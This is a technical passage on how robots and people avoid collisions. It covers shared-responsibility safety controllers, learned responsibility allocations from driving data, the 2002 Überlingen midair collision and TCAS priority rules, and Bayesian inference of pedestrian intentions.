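The condition restricts only the difference between u₁ and u₂, so many pairs of accelerations satisfy it. If a central computer has both robots' desired accelerations, it can choose the pair that minimises the sum of the squared changes to them. This optimisation problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. For two robots, the solution changes both accelerations by the same amount in opposite directions along the line between their centres.

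Without communication, each robot has to choose its own acceleration without knowing the other's. Santillo and Jankovic write the limit for robot 1 as

χa + 2ξ·u₁ ≥ 0,

and the limit for robot 2 is the same with −u₂ in place of u₁. The number χ (chi) sets the share. With χ = 1, a robot takes full responsibility and plans as if the other will keep its velocity. With χ = 1/2, the two take equal shares.

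Two robots that both take full responsibility (χ = 1) can be less safe than two that share it. When a is negative, they are at least as safe, because each does all the braking that the pair needs and together they do twice as much. But when a is positive, each robot can use all of the slack. For example, if the centres of the two robots are 4.6 m apart, their accelerations towards each other may total 0.52 m/s². Each robot may use all 0.52 m/s², so together they can reach 1.04 m/s², twice the limit.

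*Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers*, a later comparison of these methods, shows two simulated robots colliding in this way. They collided when both calculated that it was safe to accelerate, not while braking, even though they updated their decisions every 50 ms.

With equal shares, adding the two robots' limits gives

(a/2 + 2ξ·u₁) + (a/2 − 2ξ·u₂) = a + 2ξ·(u₁ − u₂) ≥ 0,

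which is exactly the condition on the pair. Equal shares therefore prevent collisions if all agents follow the rule and every agent's optimisation problem has a solution. The shares need not be halves, as long as they add up to one. Celi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deconfliction of Motion Paths with Traffic Inspired Rules*, set them in proportion to how hard each agent can accelerate, so a robot with a limit of 3 m/s² does three quarters of the avoiding when it meets a forklift with a limit of 1 m/s².

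### When one robot's problem has no solution

With several robots nearby, each one has to satisfy a separate limit for every neighbour using only its own acceleration. If a robot is between two others, moving away from one may bring it too close to the other, so that no acceleration satisfies both limits. The robot can then brake, but this does not always prevent a collision. In a case given in the comparison, two robots pass on either side of a third that is standing still. The middle robot has no solution, and braking changes nothing because it is already stationary. The other two do have solutions, so they keep moving on the assumption that the middle robot will do half of the avoiding, and they hit it.

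The central problem always has a solution, whatever the number of robots, provided that they can brake hard enough. If every robot brakes at l₁ times its own velocity, then u₁ − u₂ = −l₁v for each pair. The terms in ξ·v cancel, leaving 2|v|² + l₀h, which is never negative when the robots are apart. At 1.5 m/s with l₁ = 5, this particular solution requires 7.5 m/s², five times the braking assumed for the robot in the earlier sections. If the brakes were weaker, the designer would have to limit the robots' speed.

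### The predictor-corrector controller

Santillo and Jankovic try to get the benefits of the central solution without communication. Each robot solves the central problem by itself, guesses what it doesn't know, and uses the other robot's observed motion to correct the guess. With two robots, robot 1 repeats these steps:

1. It measures the relative position and velocity and calculates a.
2. It chooses accelerations for both robots. It knows its own desired acceleration and assumes that the other's is zero.
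3. It carries out its own part of the solution. The other part is its prediction of what robot 2 will do.
4. It measures robot 2's actual acceleration and subtracts the prediction.
5. At the next step, it assumes that robot 2 will depart from the new prediction by that same difference, and solves the problem again.

The delay of one step is necessary because the prediction depends on the correction and the correction depends on the prediction.

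Santillo and Jankovic prove that when two robots both run this controller, the corrections stay bounded and any violation of the pair's condition is at most proportional to the time between steps. The violation occurs because each correction is one step old, so it disappears if the robots' desired accelerations hardly change from one step to the next.

The controller also adapts when the other agent does nothing. Suppose the pair needs 0.8 m/s² of braking in total and robot 2 supplies none. Robot 1 first brakes at 0.4 m/s² and predicts the same from robot 2. This prediction is 0.4 m/s² too high, so at the next step robot 1 plans for a total of 1.2 m/s² and brakes at half of that, 0.6 m/s². Its braking then rises to 0.7, 0.75 and 0.775 m/s², with the shortfall halving at each step. With steps of 50 ms, robot 1 supplies 97% of the required braking after 0.2 s.

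For this case Santillo and Jankovic prove a similar bound, which holds over any finite period if the time steps are short enough. They tested it with an agent that kept steering straight at the robot. A margin of just over 1% of the robot's radius was enough to prevent contact, and shortening the time steps from 50 to 10 ms cut the necessary margin by a factor of six. However, the pursuer kept the robot from reaching its destination and settling there.

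These results assume that a robot can accelerate as hard as its solution requires. If one of the robots in the aisle has to do all the braking under the condition above, its deceleration peaks at 1.65 m/s². Brakes rated at 1.5 m/s² can't supply that, so the robot must reverse or steer. The controller also needs the other agent's acceleration. Santillo and Jankovic suggest estimating it from changes in measured velocity, but the estimate can be noisy, particularly for a pedestrian whose body sways with each step.

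The proofs cover only two agents. For larger groups, the evidence comes from the comparison, which simulated five robots moving between random positions inside a circle. Each controller ran from the same 100 starting arrangements, with a limit of 100 s per run and no safety margin. Negative values of h mean robots overlapped.

| Controller | Mean time to finish | Longest time | Runs never finished | Runs in which a problem had no solution | Lowest h |
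|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 12.98 s | 22.15 s | 0 | 0 | −0.002 |
| Full responsibility | 17.44 s | 67.20 s | 3 | 27 | −2.84 |
| Equal shares | 17.26 s | 84.75 s | 4 | 32 | −1.53 |
| Predictor-corrector | 12.76 s | 23.75 s | 0 | 0 | −0.015 |

The times exclude runs that never finished. When a problem had no solution, the simulation used the acceleration that violated the limits least. Enlarging the robots' safety distance removed the overlaps under full responsibility and equal shares but made gridlock more common, leaving 11 runs unfinished under full responsibility and 5 under equal shares. The predictor-corrector controller did about as well as the central one in these tests, where every robot ran the same software.

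### Which side to pass on

Two robots can agree on how much each should do and still fail to get past each other. When Santillo and Jankovic sent two simulated robots exactly head-on towards each other's starting points, both braked and stopped face to face. This happened because the condition on the pair depends only on acceleration along the line between their centres, so the smallest correction that satisfies it also acts along that line. In a perfectly symmetrical encounter, the controller can therefore brake the robots but not steer them. The robots eventually started moving again and passed each other, probably because the limited precision of the optimisation software had broken the symmetry.

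Celi and colleagues define a *deadlock* as a state in which an agent is at rest with zero safe acceleration but nonzero desired acceleration. A deadlock involves no collision, so a proof of safety does not rule it out.

Robots that can steer may have the opposite problem. If each assumes that the other will hold its course, both swerve. Each then sees that the other has moved aside, concludes that its original path is clear, and turns back into the other's way. Van den Berg and colleagues designed reciprocal velocity obstacles to prevent this oscillation by having each agent make only half of the change needed to avoid the collision. Santillo and Jankovic point out that the agents must still implicitly agree on which side to pass, or they may keep switching sides in a "reciprocal dance", like two people in a corridor.

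In the aisle, one robot can clear the other by accelerating sideways at about 0.25 m/s². If both steer to their own right, about 0.13 m/s² each is enough, because their sideways movements add up. But if one steers to its right and the other to its left, both drift towards the same wall at the same rate, so they stay on a collision course even though each has done its share of the avoidance.

A traffic rule such as "keep right" solves this by giving both agents the same instruction before they meet. Celi and colleagues build one into the controller. It detects a *quasi-deadlock*, in which an agent's speed and acceleration have both fallen below set thresholds while its desired acceleration is still above a set threshold, so the agent can react before it stops completely. The controller then adds a sideways component equal to k times the size of the desired acceleration, to the left if k is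 positive and to the right if it is negative. With k = −0.2, a robot that wants to accelerate forwards at 1 m/s² will also try to accelerate to the right at 0.2 m/s². The safety condition still applies to the modified acceleration, so the rule does not loosen the limits on how the robot can accelerate.

They compared this with the original controller in 500 simulated encounters with random sideways offsets. With the rule, the robots always reached their goals within the 60 s limit. They were faster than with the original controller when almost perfectly aligned, but slower at some other offsets. In tests with small wheeled robots, a pair slightly on the wrong side followed the rule and steered right. A pair far enough over on the wrong side simply drove past, because they never came close enough to block each other.

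People do not always keep to the local rule, especially in places like car parks, so Celi and colleagues also let the robot estimate the other agent's k. If the robot knows the other agent's goal and actual acceleration, it can calculate which sideways preference would explain the difference between them. When the other agent is accelerating as hard as it can, the calculation still gives the correct side but may underestimate the strength of the preference. In their example, a robot that preferred the left met one that a person was driving with a joystick. About four seconds into the run, the person steered clearly to the right, and the first robot changed its preference to match.

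Only one person took part, in a little over ten runs, and the robot had access to the person's goal and joystick commands, which a robot in a real car park does not. Adapting to the other agent can also bring back the problem that the rule was meant to solve. If the person also gives up a preferred side to suit the robot, they may both switch at once. The section on predicting reactions discusses how two agents settle on one of several workable outcomes.

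### Learning the shares from drivers

Equal shares describe traffic poorly, because a driver who follows another car is expected to do most of the avoidance. Several research groups have tried to learn each agent's share from recordings. They call this share "responsibility", meaning how much the agent contributes to avoiding a collision, which is different from legal blame.

In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) start from equal shares and add an adjustment for each car. A neural network calculates the adjustments from the road layout and the cars' relative motion. A positive adjustment means that the car must do more than an equal share. If the adjustments add up to zero or more, the individual limits together are still at least as strict as the condition on the group, so the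 proof for equal shares still applies if the cars obey their limits.

Learning the adjustments is difficult because a recording does not show whether a driver slowed down to avoid a collision or just wanted to go more slowly. Cosner and colleagues therefore favour the largest responsibility consistent with what the drivers did. Trained on recordings from Boston, the network gave more responsibility to a car behind than to one in front, and more to a car waiting at an intersection than to one already crossing.

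They then used the learned shares as a safety filter for a simulated car whose planner they had deliberately set to accelerate too readily. They compared these shares with an even split and with a worst-case assumption about the other cars.

| | Worst case | Even split | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations in simulation | 0.833% | 2.50% | 0.833% |
| Time spent off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
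| Distance score | 290.21 | 309.21 | 307.84 |
| Violations by recorded human drivers | 43.99% | 8.13% | 9.51% |

The worst-case assumption fits human driving badly, since the drivers in the held-out recordings violated it 44% of the time. The learned shares also appear to combine the safety of the worst-case filter with nearly the speed of the even split, but the evidence for this is weaker. The test had only 120 scenarios of 10 s each. If violations are counted per scenario, the percentages correspond to one for the learned shares, one for the worst-case filter and three for the even split, a difference that could easily be chance. The human drivers also broke the learned limits slightly more often than those of the even split.

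Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define the shares by how costly it is for each agent to change its plans. Their model chooses the accelerations that minimise

γ₁|u₁ − u₁*|² + γ₂|u₂ − u₂*|²

subject to the condition on the pair, where the stars mark the desired accelerations and the weights γ add up to one. (The full version has small extra terms that keep the problem solvable.) A larger weight means less responsibility, because changing that agent's plans costs more. If the two accelerations affect the condition equally, the changes are in inverse proportion to the weights. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the robots in the aisle would divide 0.75 m/s² of braking into 0.15 and 0.60 m/s².

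To learn the weights, the program starts with a guess, solves the problem for each recorded moment, and adjusts the guess to reduce the difference between the solution and what the drivers did. Remy and colleagues applied this to pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance. According to the learned weights, the slower car usually gave way when a faster car came from behind.

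When the cars started side by side at the same speed, the model learned that both were always equally responsible, whatever their positions. Which driver went first varied between those runs, and a model that gives a single answer averages the two outcomes. The average can be worse than either, because two cars that each slow down a little are still side by side. The equal split may therefore describe a compromise that none of the drivers chose.

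Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, replace the single allocation of responsibility with a probability distribution over allocations. Their neural network takes the scene and a set of random numbers and produces one plausible allocation, and new random numbers produce others. Training puts each allocation into the same kind of optimisation problem and compares the resulting accelerations with the recorded ones, because the data contain no correct allocations to compare against.

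They first tested the method on artificial data in which one of two agents, equally likely to be either, did most of the avoiding. The network recovered both possibilities instead of averaging them. They then trained it on five minutes of drone recordings of an intersection. In one example, a car approached the stop while another that had arrived earlier waited. At first the model predicted that the approaching car might either speed up or slow down. As the car came closer, the model assigned it more and more of the responsibility, as one would expect for the later arrival.

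The predictions were less accurate than those of a similar network that predicted accelerations directly. Over one second, the average position error was 0.18 to 0.22 m, depending on the version, compared with 0.14 m for that network. The error exceeded 1 m at some point in 9 to 10% of the predictions, compared with 1.3%. Remy and colleagues accept this because they aim to explain interactions more than to forecast them. Most cars in the recordings were driving at nearly constant speed, which led two versions of the model to assign everyone the same weight in every situation.

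The weights also depend on what the researchers assume each driver wants. In the intersection study, they assumed every driver wanted to reach 10 m/s, so a driver content to go slowly would look considerate. A learned share is only a prediction of what the other driver will do. If a controller brakes just enough to do 20% of the avoidance because people in the other driver's position usually do the other 80%, it relies on that driver just as much as a controller designed for an even split does.

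### Agreeing by message

Airliners avoid much of this guesswork by exchanging messages. The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* describes their collision avoidance system, TCAS. Each aircraft's unit interrogates the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates the time until closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, it alerts the crew when that time falls below 48 s. The crew should then look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet, because the display is not precise enough to guide a manoeuvre and the manoeuvre would not be coordinated with the other aircraft.

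At 35 s the unit issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry the system, their units coordinate first, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The design assumes that pilots reach 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds, without waiting for permission from air traffic control. If the projected separation is still too small, the unit can call for 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the direction.

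On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on crossing courses. The only controller on duty was working at two radar screens about three metres apart. His automatic conflict warning was partly out of service for maintenance, and so was the telephone on which a neighbouring control centre tried to warn him. The FAA gives this sequence for the last 50 seconds:

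- **21:34:42.** Both crews receive the traffic alert.
- **21:34:49.** The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet.
- **21:34:56.** TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew begins to descend. In the Tupolev, the copilot points out the instruction to climb, but the commander answers that the controller is "guiding us down".
- **21:35:03.** The controller repeats the instruction to descend.
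- **21:35:10.** TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster.
- **21:35:19.** The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, while the controller is busy at the other screen.
- **21:35:24.** TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster.
- **21:35:32.** The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet.

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The units had coordinated a safe pair of manoeuvres. The controller's instruction could also have separated the aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level, since the collision happened more than 1,000 feet below their original height. They collided because one crew followed the units' plan and the other followed the controller's. The same mismatch happens on a smaller scale when the robot and the person in the aisle each slow down to let the other pass.

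The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, names two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending after a TCAS advisory to climb. The report also found that the international rules, national regulations and operating instructions for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Each crew was following its own procedures. The Tupolev's flight manual, as the FAA quotes it, described the controller's instructions as "the most important tool" and TCAS as an additional instrument, while the Boeing's manual instructed its crew to follow the advisory.

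Regulators already had a warning from January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people almost collided after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that conflicted with its TCAS advisory (Albright, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*). US rules already gave TCAS priority in such a conflict, but the international rules did not specify which instruction pilots should follow.

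The German investigators' remedy was a strict order of priority. According to their report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, the system allows "only one procedure" after a resolution advisory, which is to follow it, even against the controller's instructions. A fleet of warehouse robots needs a similar rule if its robots exchange messages directly and also take orders from a central dispatcher. The rule must specify which instruction takes priority, and each robot must be able to rely on every other robot following it.

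## Estimating intention from motion

Because a pedestrian has no transponder, a robot in an aisle has to infer from the person's movements whether they intend to go first. Roboticists use *intention* for the hidden goal, manoeuvre or willingness to give way that explains an agent's motion. Since a controller cannot measure intention, it keeps a short list of *types*, each a hypothesis about the other agent together with the actions that an agent of that kind may take. It assigns a probability to each type and updates these probabilities, called its *belief*, with each new measurement.

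### From a speed reading to a belief

The controller updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) = P(u | θ) b(θ) / Σ P(u | θ′) b(θ′).

Here θ is a type, u is the action the robot has just observed, and b(θ) is the probability of the type before the observation. The likelihood, P(u | θ), is the probability that an agent of that type takes that action. The sum over all the types on the list makes the new probabilities add up to one.

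Suppose the robot's list has two types, "keep going" and "give way", each with a starting probability of 0.5. The predicted walking speed is 1.2 m/s for "keep going" and 0.6 m/s for "give way", each with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. The robot then measures 0.8 m/s, which is two standard deviations below the first prediction and one above the second. The height of a bell curve z standard deviations from its centre is proportional to e^(−z²/2), so the likelihoods are in the ratio 0.135 to 0.607. The new probability of "keep going" is 0.135/(0.135 + 0.607), or about 0.18.

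The starting probabilities matter as much as the reading. If the designer had given "keep going" a starting probability of 0.9, the same measurement would have lowered it to 0.67. A measured speed of s m/s multiplies the odds of "keep going" against "give way" by e^(15s − 13.5). At 0.9 m/s this factor is 1, so the measurement leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Noisily rational people

Choosing a speed and a spread for every type is impractical when the person can walk anywhere in a room. Many controllers therefore derive the likelihoods from what a person of each type wants. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use a *noisily rational* model, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its value to the person:

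P(u | x) = e^(βQ(x, u)) / Σ e^(βQ(x, u′)).

Q(x, u) is the value of taking action u in state x, and the sum covers every available action. In their example of a small drone flying around a walker, the value of the walker's step is minus the sum of its length and the distance then remaining to the walker's goal. Each possible goal gives a different Q, so the types can be a list of goals, and Bayes' rule shifts probability towards the goals that make the observed steps more likely.

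The number β sets how strictly people follow their interests. For a walker 5 m from a goal, a 1 m step straight towards it has value −1 − 4 = −5, and a 1 m step sideways has value −1 − √26, about −6.1. The straight step is about 59,000 times as likely as a given sideways step when β = 10, but only 1.06 times as likely when β = 0.05, at which point the walker seems to move almost at random.

### Counting the same evidence twice

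People's walking speed hardly changes in a tenth of a second, so a controller that measures speed ten times a second will probably measure 0.8 m/s again at the next reading. If it treats the readings as independent, it multiplies the odds of "keep going" by 0.22 each time. The probability of "keep going" drops to 0.05 after two readings, 0.01 after three, and about three in ten million after one second. A planner that ignores types with a probability below 1%, a shortcut examined in a later section, would stop preparing for "keep going" after four readings.

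The mistake is to treat the whole 0.2 m/s spread as noise that is new in each reading. Much of it comes from differences between people. Someone who intends to go first may be a slow walker, and will then be slow in all ten readings. Suppose 0.03 of the 0.04 variance comes from such lasting differences and 0.01 from noise that is new each time. The average of n readings then has a variance of 0.03 + 0.01/n. Ten readings of 0.8 m/s lower the probability of "keep going" to 0.13, and it never falls below 0.12 however long the person continues at that speed.

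One repair is to raise each likelihood to a power below one. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) concerns forecasts made with language models, where multiplying the likelihoods of dependent observations also counts too much evidence. With a power of 0.1, ten identical readings count as one and the belief stays at 0.18. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) estimates the goal of a person steering a remote robot from hand commands and gaze. It states the independence assumption explicitly and includes a coefficient between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly the belief converges. Fisac and colleagues let the belief drift slightly back towards equal probabilities between readings, which gives old observations less weight. Each of these methods has a parameter whose right value depends on how long people's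 deviations last, which the designer has to find out from recordings.

### When the true intention is not on the list

Bayes' rule compares the types only with one another. Suppose the person in the aisle breaks into a run at 2 m/s. That speed is four standard deviations above the mean for "keep going" and seven above the mean for "give way", so neither type explains it. Bayes' rule still makes "keep going" almost certain, because it fits less badly than "give way". The controller then predicts that the person will reach the crossing in 4 s, but at 2 m/s the person would get there in 2.4 s.

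*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulation in which a robot predicts a person's motion using only two possible goals. The person walks at normal speed straight between them to a third. Each step straight ahead is moderately likely under both modelled goals, but a long series of such steps has a low probability. The Bayesian forecast therefore gives too little weight to the positions straight ahead, and the robot collides with the person.

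Their alternative uses the probabilities only to decide which actions to treat as possible. An action qualifies if its probability is above a chosen threshold, and the robot avoids every position the person could reach through those actions. Moving straight ahead passes the threshold, so the robot leaves room for it. The area it avoids is larger than the Bayesian forecast but smaller than the area the person could physically reach. The method still depends on the list being good enough to separate likely actions from unlikely ones.

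Giving a type an initial probability of zero has the same effect as leaving it out of the model, because Bayes' rule multiplies by that probability and no evidence can raise it. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tested a vehicle near pedestrians hidden from its view. With no initial belief in a hidden pedestrian, the vehicle collided in 100% of runs in which one suddenly appeared and 95.8% of those in which one suddenly stopped. For a hesitant pedestrian, raising the initial belief from 0 to 0.2 cut the collision rate from 39.2% to 3.3%.

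A designer can also reserve some probability for a third type, "anything else". In the aisle, this type could start with a probability of 0.05, with the other two sharing the remaining 0.95, and treat all speeds from 0 to 3 m/s as equally likely. A reading of 2 m/s would then raise its probability to 0.98, while a reading of 1.2 m/s would lower it to 0.02, so the type has little effect in ordinary encounters. The controller can use a rise in this probability to detect that its other predictions have failed, but the type doesn't predict what the person will do next.

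### Confidence-based prediction

Fisac and colleagues build that warning into the noisily rational model by treating β as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person's behavior, which they call *model confidence*. The controller keeps a probability distribution over about ten values of β and updates it with Bayes' rule after each step.

The walker 5 m from a goal can now step forwards, backwards or to either side. The model gives a particular sideways step a probability of about 1.7 in 100,000 with β = 10 and about one in four with β = 0.05. If the two values are equally likely at first, a single sideways step reduces the probability of β = 10 to less than one in ten thousand. The forecast then spreads in all directions, and the robot keeps farther away. When the walker heads for the goal again, confidence rises again and the forecast narrows. *Bridging Safety and Learning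 in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) compares the forecasts with the worst-case set of positions that the walker could reach. Even a low-confidence forecast stays inside that set.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three layouts. They replayed each walk to a simulated drone, which accepted a plan only if it estimated the chance of collision at 1% or less. The drone either inferred β or used a fixed value of 0.05 or 10.

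- Where people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew, all three versions kept similar distances, so inferring β did no harm.
- Where people walked around a coffee spill that the drone did not know about, the version that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance. Both fixed versions came closer to the walker, and both took longer to reach their destination.
- Where people visited two known goals and then an unknown one, the distances were similar, but the drone that inferred β finished several seconds sooner.

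The recorded walkers could not respond to the drone, and the model assumes that people never do. Fisac and colleagues argue that a person who avoids the robot only adds to safety. That is often true, but not when the person and the robot slow down at the same time to let each other pass.

The method works without a list of goals. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies it to Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts how nearby drivers will act, and widens the network's error margins when confidence is low.

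Widening the forecast isn't always the right response when a pedestrian moves unexpectedly. Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning When to Adapt* that a pedestrian who steps aside for the robot also departs from a forecast that assumed no reaction. If the robot responds by increasing its margin, it becomes more cautious just as the person has made room for it.

### Who will help to avoid the collision

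To make use of such help, the controller has to estimate whether it will come. Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick (2021), in *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling*, represent this with a *danger-awareness coefficient*, here written c. In their model, a person chooses the action that minimises

cost of not reaching the goal + c × cost of being near the robot,

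where the second cost shrinks exponentially with distance. A person with c = 1 is "concerned": aware of the danger and willing to act on it. A person with c = 0 may not have seen the robot, may be careless, or may think that avoiding collisions is the robot's job. The controller doesn't have to know which, since all three walk on in the same way.

The model mixes this deliberate choice with occasional random actions, so that one odd step cannot make it certain. In the paper's simulation, a pedestrian can stop, or walk or run in either direction, and one action in ten is chosen at random from these five. Suppose a concerned pedestrian would stop and an unconcerned one would walk on. If the pedestrian walks on, the likelihoods are 0.02 for concerned and 0.92 for unconcerned, and the probability of "concerned" falls from 0.5 to about 0.02. If the car is still so far away that both would walk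 on, the likelihoods are equal and the probability stays at 0.5. The car can only learn whether a pedestrian is concerned once it is close enough to affect a concerned pedestrian's choice, and by then it has less time to act on what it learns.

Hosseinzadeh and colleagues therefore have the car give a warning signal, such as flashing its headlights, when the risk of collision begins to restrict its plan. The signal can alert somebody who has not noticed the car, and their response helps the car estimate c. In simulation, a previously unaware pedestrian ran back to the pavement after the signal, and the car continued without stopping. The car had to stop completely for an unconcerned pedestrian. A concerned pedestrian who misjudged the car's position reacted late or in the wrong direction, which could mislead the car about c and make it stop unnecessarily.

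*Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, 2025) moved the method to a physical robot, the small wheeled LoCoBot. The robot tracked a person's legs with a laser scanner while the two headed for separate goals, and it limited the predicted probability of collision to 5% at each step. It distinguished a concerned person from an unconcerned one, and its forecasts narrowed as it learned. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh report that the unconcerned person caused 62% more deviation from the robot's path. However, their deviation index sums the robot's squared distance from its goal at every time step, so it rises when the robot waits as well as when it swerves.

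These tests show that the method can run on real hardware, but they give little evidence of how often it is right, because the results compare just one encounter of each kind. The robot also moved slowly, at no more than 0.1 m/s along each axis, and planned two steps ahead at two updates a second, a horizon of about one second. That would be shorter than the 1.2 s that the robot in the aisle needs to stop. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh name the amount of computation, which grows with the horizon, as the main obstacle to wider use.

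Santjoko and colleagues report error rates for the Bayesian estimator from the danger-signalling work, used without its warning signal, and for a neural network that infers from recent motion whether each pedestrian reacts to the robot. They simulated crowds of 20 pedestrians in a 12 m square. For recorded people, they used annotations of avoiding and neutral behaviour near a moving robot as a proxy for whether each person reacted to it.

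| | Bayesian estimator | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in simulated crowds | 72.2% | 84.8% |
| Judged reactive when nobody was | 27.4% | 12.6% |
| Balanced accuracy on recorded people | 68.8% | 73.0% |
| Runs with a collision, crowds of both kinds | 6.56% | 4.85% |

Balanced accuracy averages the scores for the two kinds of people, so guessing would score 50%. In simulation, the network beats the Bayesian estimator by more than 12 percentage points, even though only the estimator received the pedestrians' goals. On real people, the network's lead shrinks to about 4 points. The Bayesian estimator probably makes errors in crowds partly because a pedestrian swerving around another pedestrian can look like one avoiding the robot.

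Wrongly expecting help is more dangerous than wrongly expecting none, because the robot may drive into a gap that never opens rather than take a longer path. A designer should therefore require stronger evidence before relying on a person's help than before planning without it. Better estimates will not prevent every failure. Even with the correct labels, the robot succeeded in only 97.1% of runs, compared with 96.05% when it used the network's estimates.

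### Recognising an intention in time

A robot may correctly infer a person's intention too late to brake. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculate how long this inference can take by including the robot's belief about the person's intention in the system's state. Each action the person takes changes both their position and the robot's belief. A search over possible sequences of actions then finds the fastest and slowest ways for the robot to reach a chosen level of certainty, such as 90%.

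Bansal and colleagues give the example of a robot that begins 90% sure that a person is moving randomly, when the person is walking more or less straight. The robot needs at least 3.2 s to become 90% sure of the truth, and up to 11.2 s if the person keeps veering 15 degrees off the line. The robot in the aisle has to start braking after 2.9 s, so with that starting belief it would recognise the person's intention too late even in the fastest case.

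How soon a robot can detect that it has misjudged a person's goal also depends on the surroundings. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated a bookshop in which the robot's model wrongly assumed that a person was heading for the door. The shortest possible detection time ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 s, or two to six measurements. In open space near the door, the person can reveal the error by walking away from it. In a cramped corner, every step that avoids the shelves also fits a route to the door, so the robot has to stay cautious for longer. Detection also took longer when the robot started with too much confidence in its model.

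Acting before there is enough evidence can be worse than waiting. In a simulated left turn across an oncoming car, a robot car that initially treated the possible predictions as equally likely committed to one after a third of a second. The smallest gap between the cars averaged −0.76 m, meaning that they overlapped.

People also change their minds. Suppose the robot in the aisle has taken ten independent readings of 1.2 m/s when the person decides to give way and slows to 0.6 m/s. Each new reading cancels one old one, so the robot needs ten more to return to even odds. The delay in detecting a change therefore grows with the time the robot has already spent watching.

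*Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (Yin, Lu and Mou, 2025) avoids this by allowing for a change of goal at every step. Before each measurement, the controller moves a little probability from each goal to the others. If the robot in the aisle moves 1% of the probability this way, the probability of "give way" rises to 0.48 after one reading of 0.6 m/s and 0.99 after two. However, no goal's probability can ever reach 1.

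In 500 simulated runs with 45 possible goals, an estimator that treated the goal as fixed gave the true goal an average probability of 0.17. Allowing the goal to change raised this to 0.31, and also estimating how directly the target moved (the role β plays above) raised it to 0.34. The simulated targets moved as the estimator's model assumes, so real people would probably be harder to follow.

More measurements of an ambiguous motion do not help much. If a person walks steadily at 0.9 m/s, the two types in the aisle stay at even odds indefinitely, and someone trying to mislead the robot could choose such a motion. A different kind of measurement can be more useful. In *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction* (Yamauchi, Tamura and colleagues, 2025), 16 students walked towards a robot that approached at 0.5 m/s, sometimes head-on. The students had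 no common preference for left or right, so no starting belief about the side would have been useful. But before they moved across, they twisted their waists towards the side they were about to take, and an ordinary camera can detect the twist.

### When the robot changes what it observes

The update in the aisle example assigned one speed to each type, whatever the robot did. Suppose a designer instead took the starting beliefs from Vassallo and colleagues' experiments, where 40% of the walkers who began ahead gave way to the robot that held its course and 13% gave way to the one that adapted. After the same reading of 0.8 m/s, the probability of "keep going" would be 0.25 for the first robot and 0.60 for the second.

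People also adjust over repeated encounters. *AToM* (2025) presents a method for predicting how people move when they meet the same robot many times. In one test, the method's first forecast failed to predict that a person would give way. In later rounds the person walked more efficiently, apparently after learning how the robot avoided people. An estimator that kept predicting that the person would give way, based on the first round, would have been wrong in those later rounds.

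Santjoko and colleagues found the same dependence while training their network. Retraining it on situations produced by the robot's own adaptive driving raised its accuracy in simulation from 77.3% to 84.8%. When simulated pedestrians could switch at any moment between reacting to the robot and ignoring it, the retrained network's accuracy was only 77.1%.

The robot's own actions can cause the motion that seems to confirm its estimate. Suppose it measures a person's speed at 0.8 m/s, takes this as a sign that the person will give way, and speeds up. The person, who had slowed only to look, now has to stop. After the next measurement, the robot is almost certain that the person intended to give way, although the person had meant to go first.

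## Predicting how the other agent will react

A controller can forecast the person's motion once, before it considers its own plans, or it can make a separate forecast for each plan, called a *conditioned forecast*. Suppose the robot in the aisle can either keep its speed or slow down to let the person go first. If the single forecast is that the person will keep walking at a steady pace, the robot must slow down to avoid a collision. With conditioned forecasts, the controller might predict that the person will slow down if the robot keeps its speed. Both plans then look safe, and the robot will probably choose the faster one, which is safe only if the person does slow down.

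Let z be the observations so far, f the people's future paths and f_R the robot's future path. The single forecast is p(f | z), and the conditioned forecast is p(f | z, f_R). A *joint forecast*, p(f_R, f | z), treats the robot as one more agent and gives a probability to each combination of paths.

### The freezing robot problem

A planner that uses a single forecast can fail in a crowd that people walk through easily. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the *freezing robot problem*. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner judges every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

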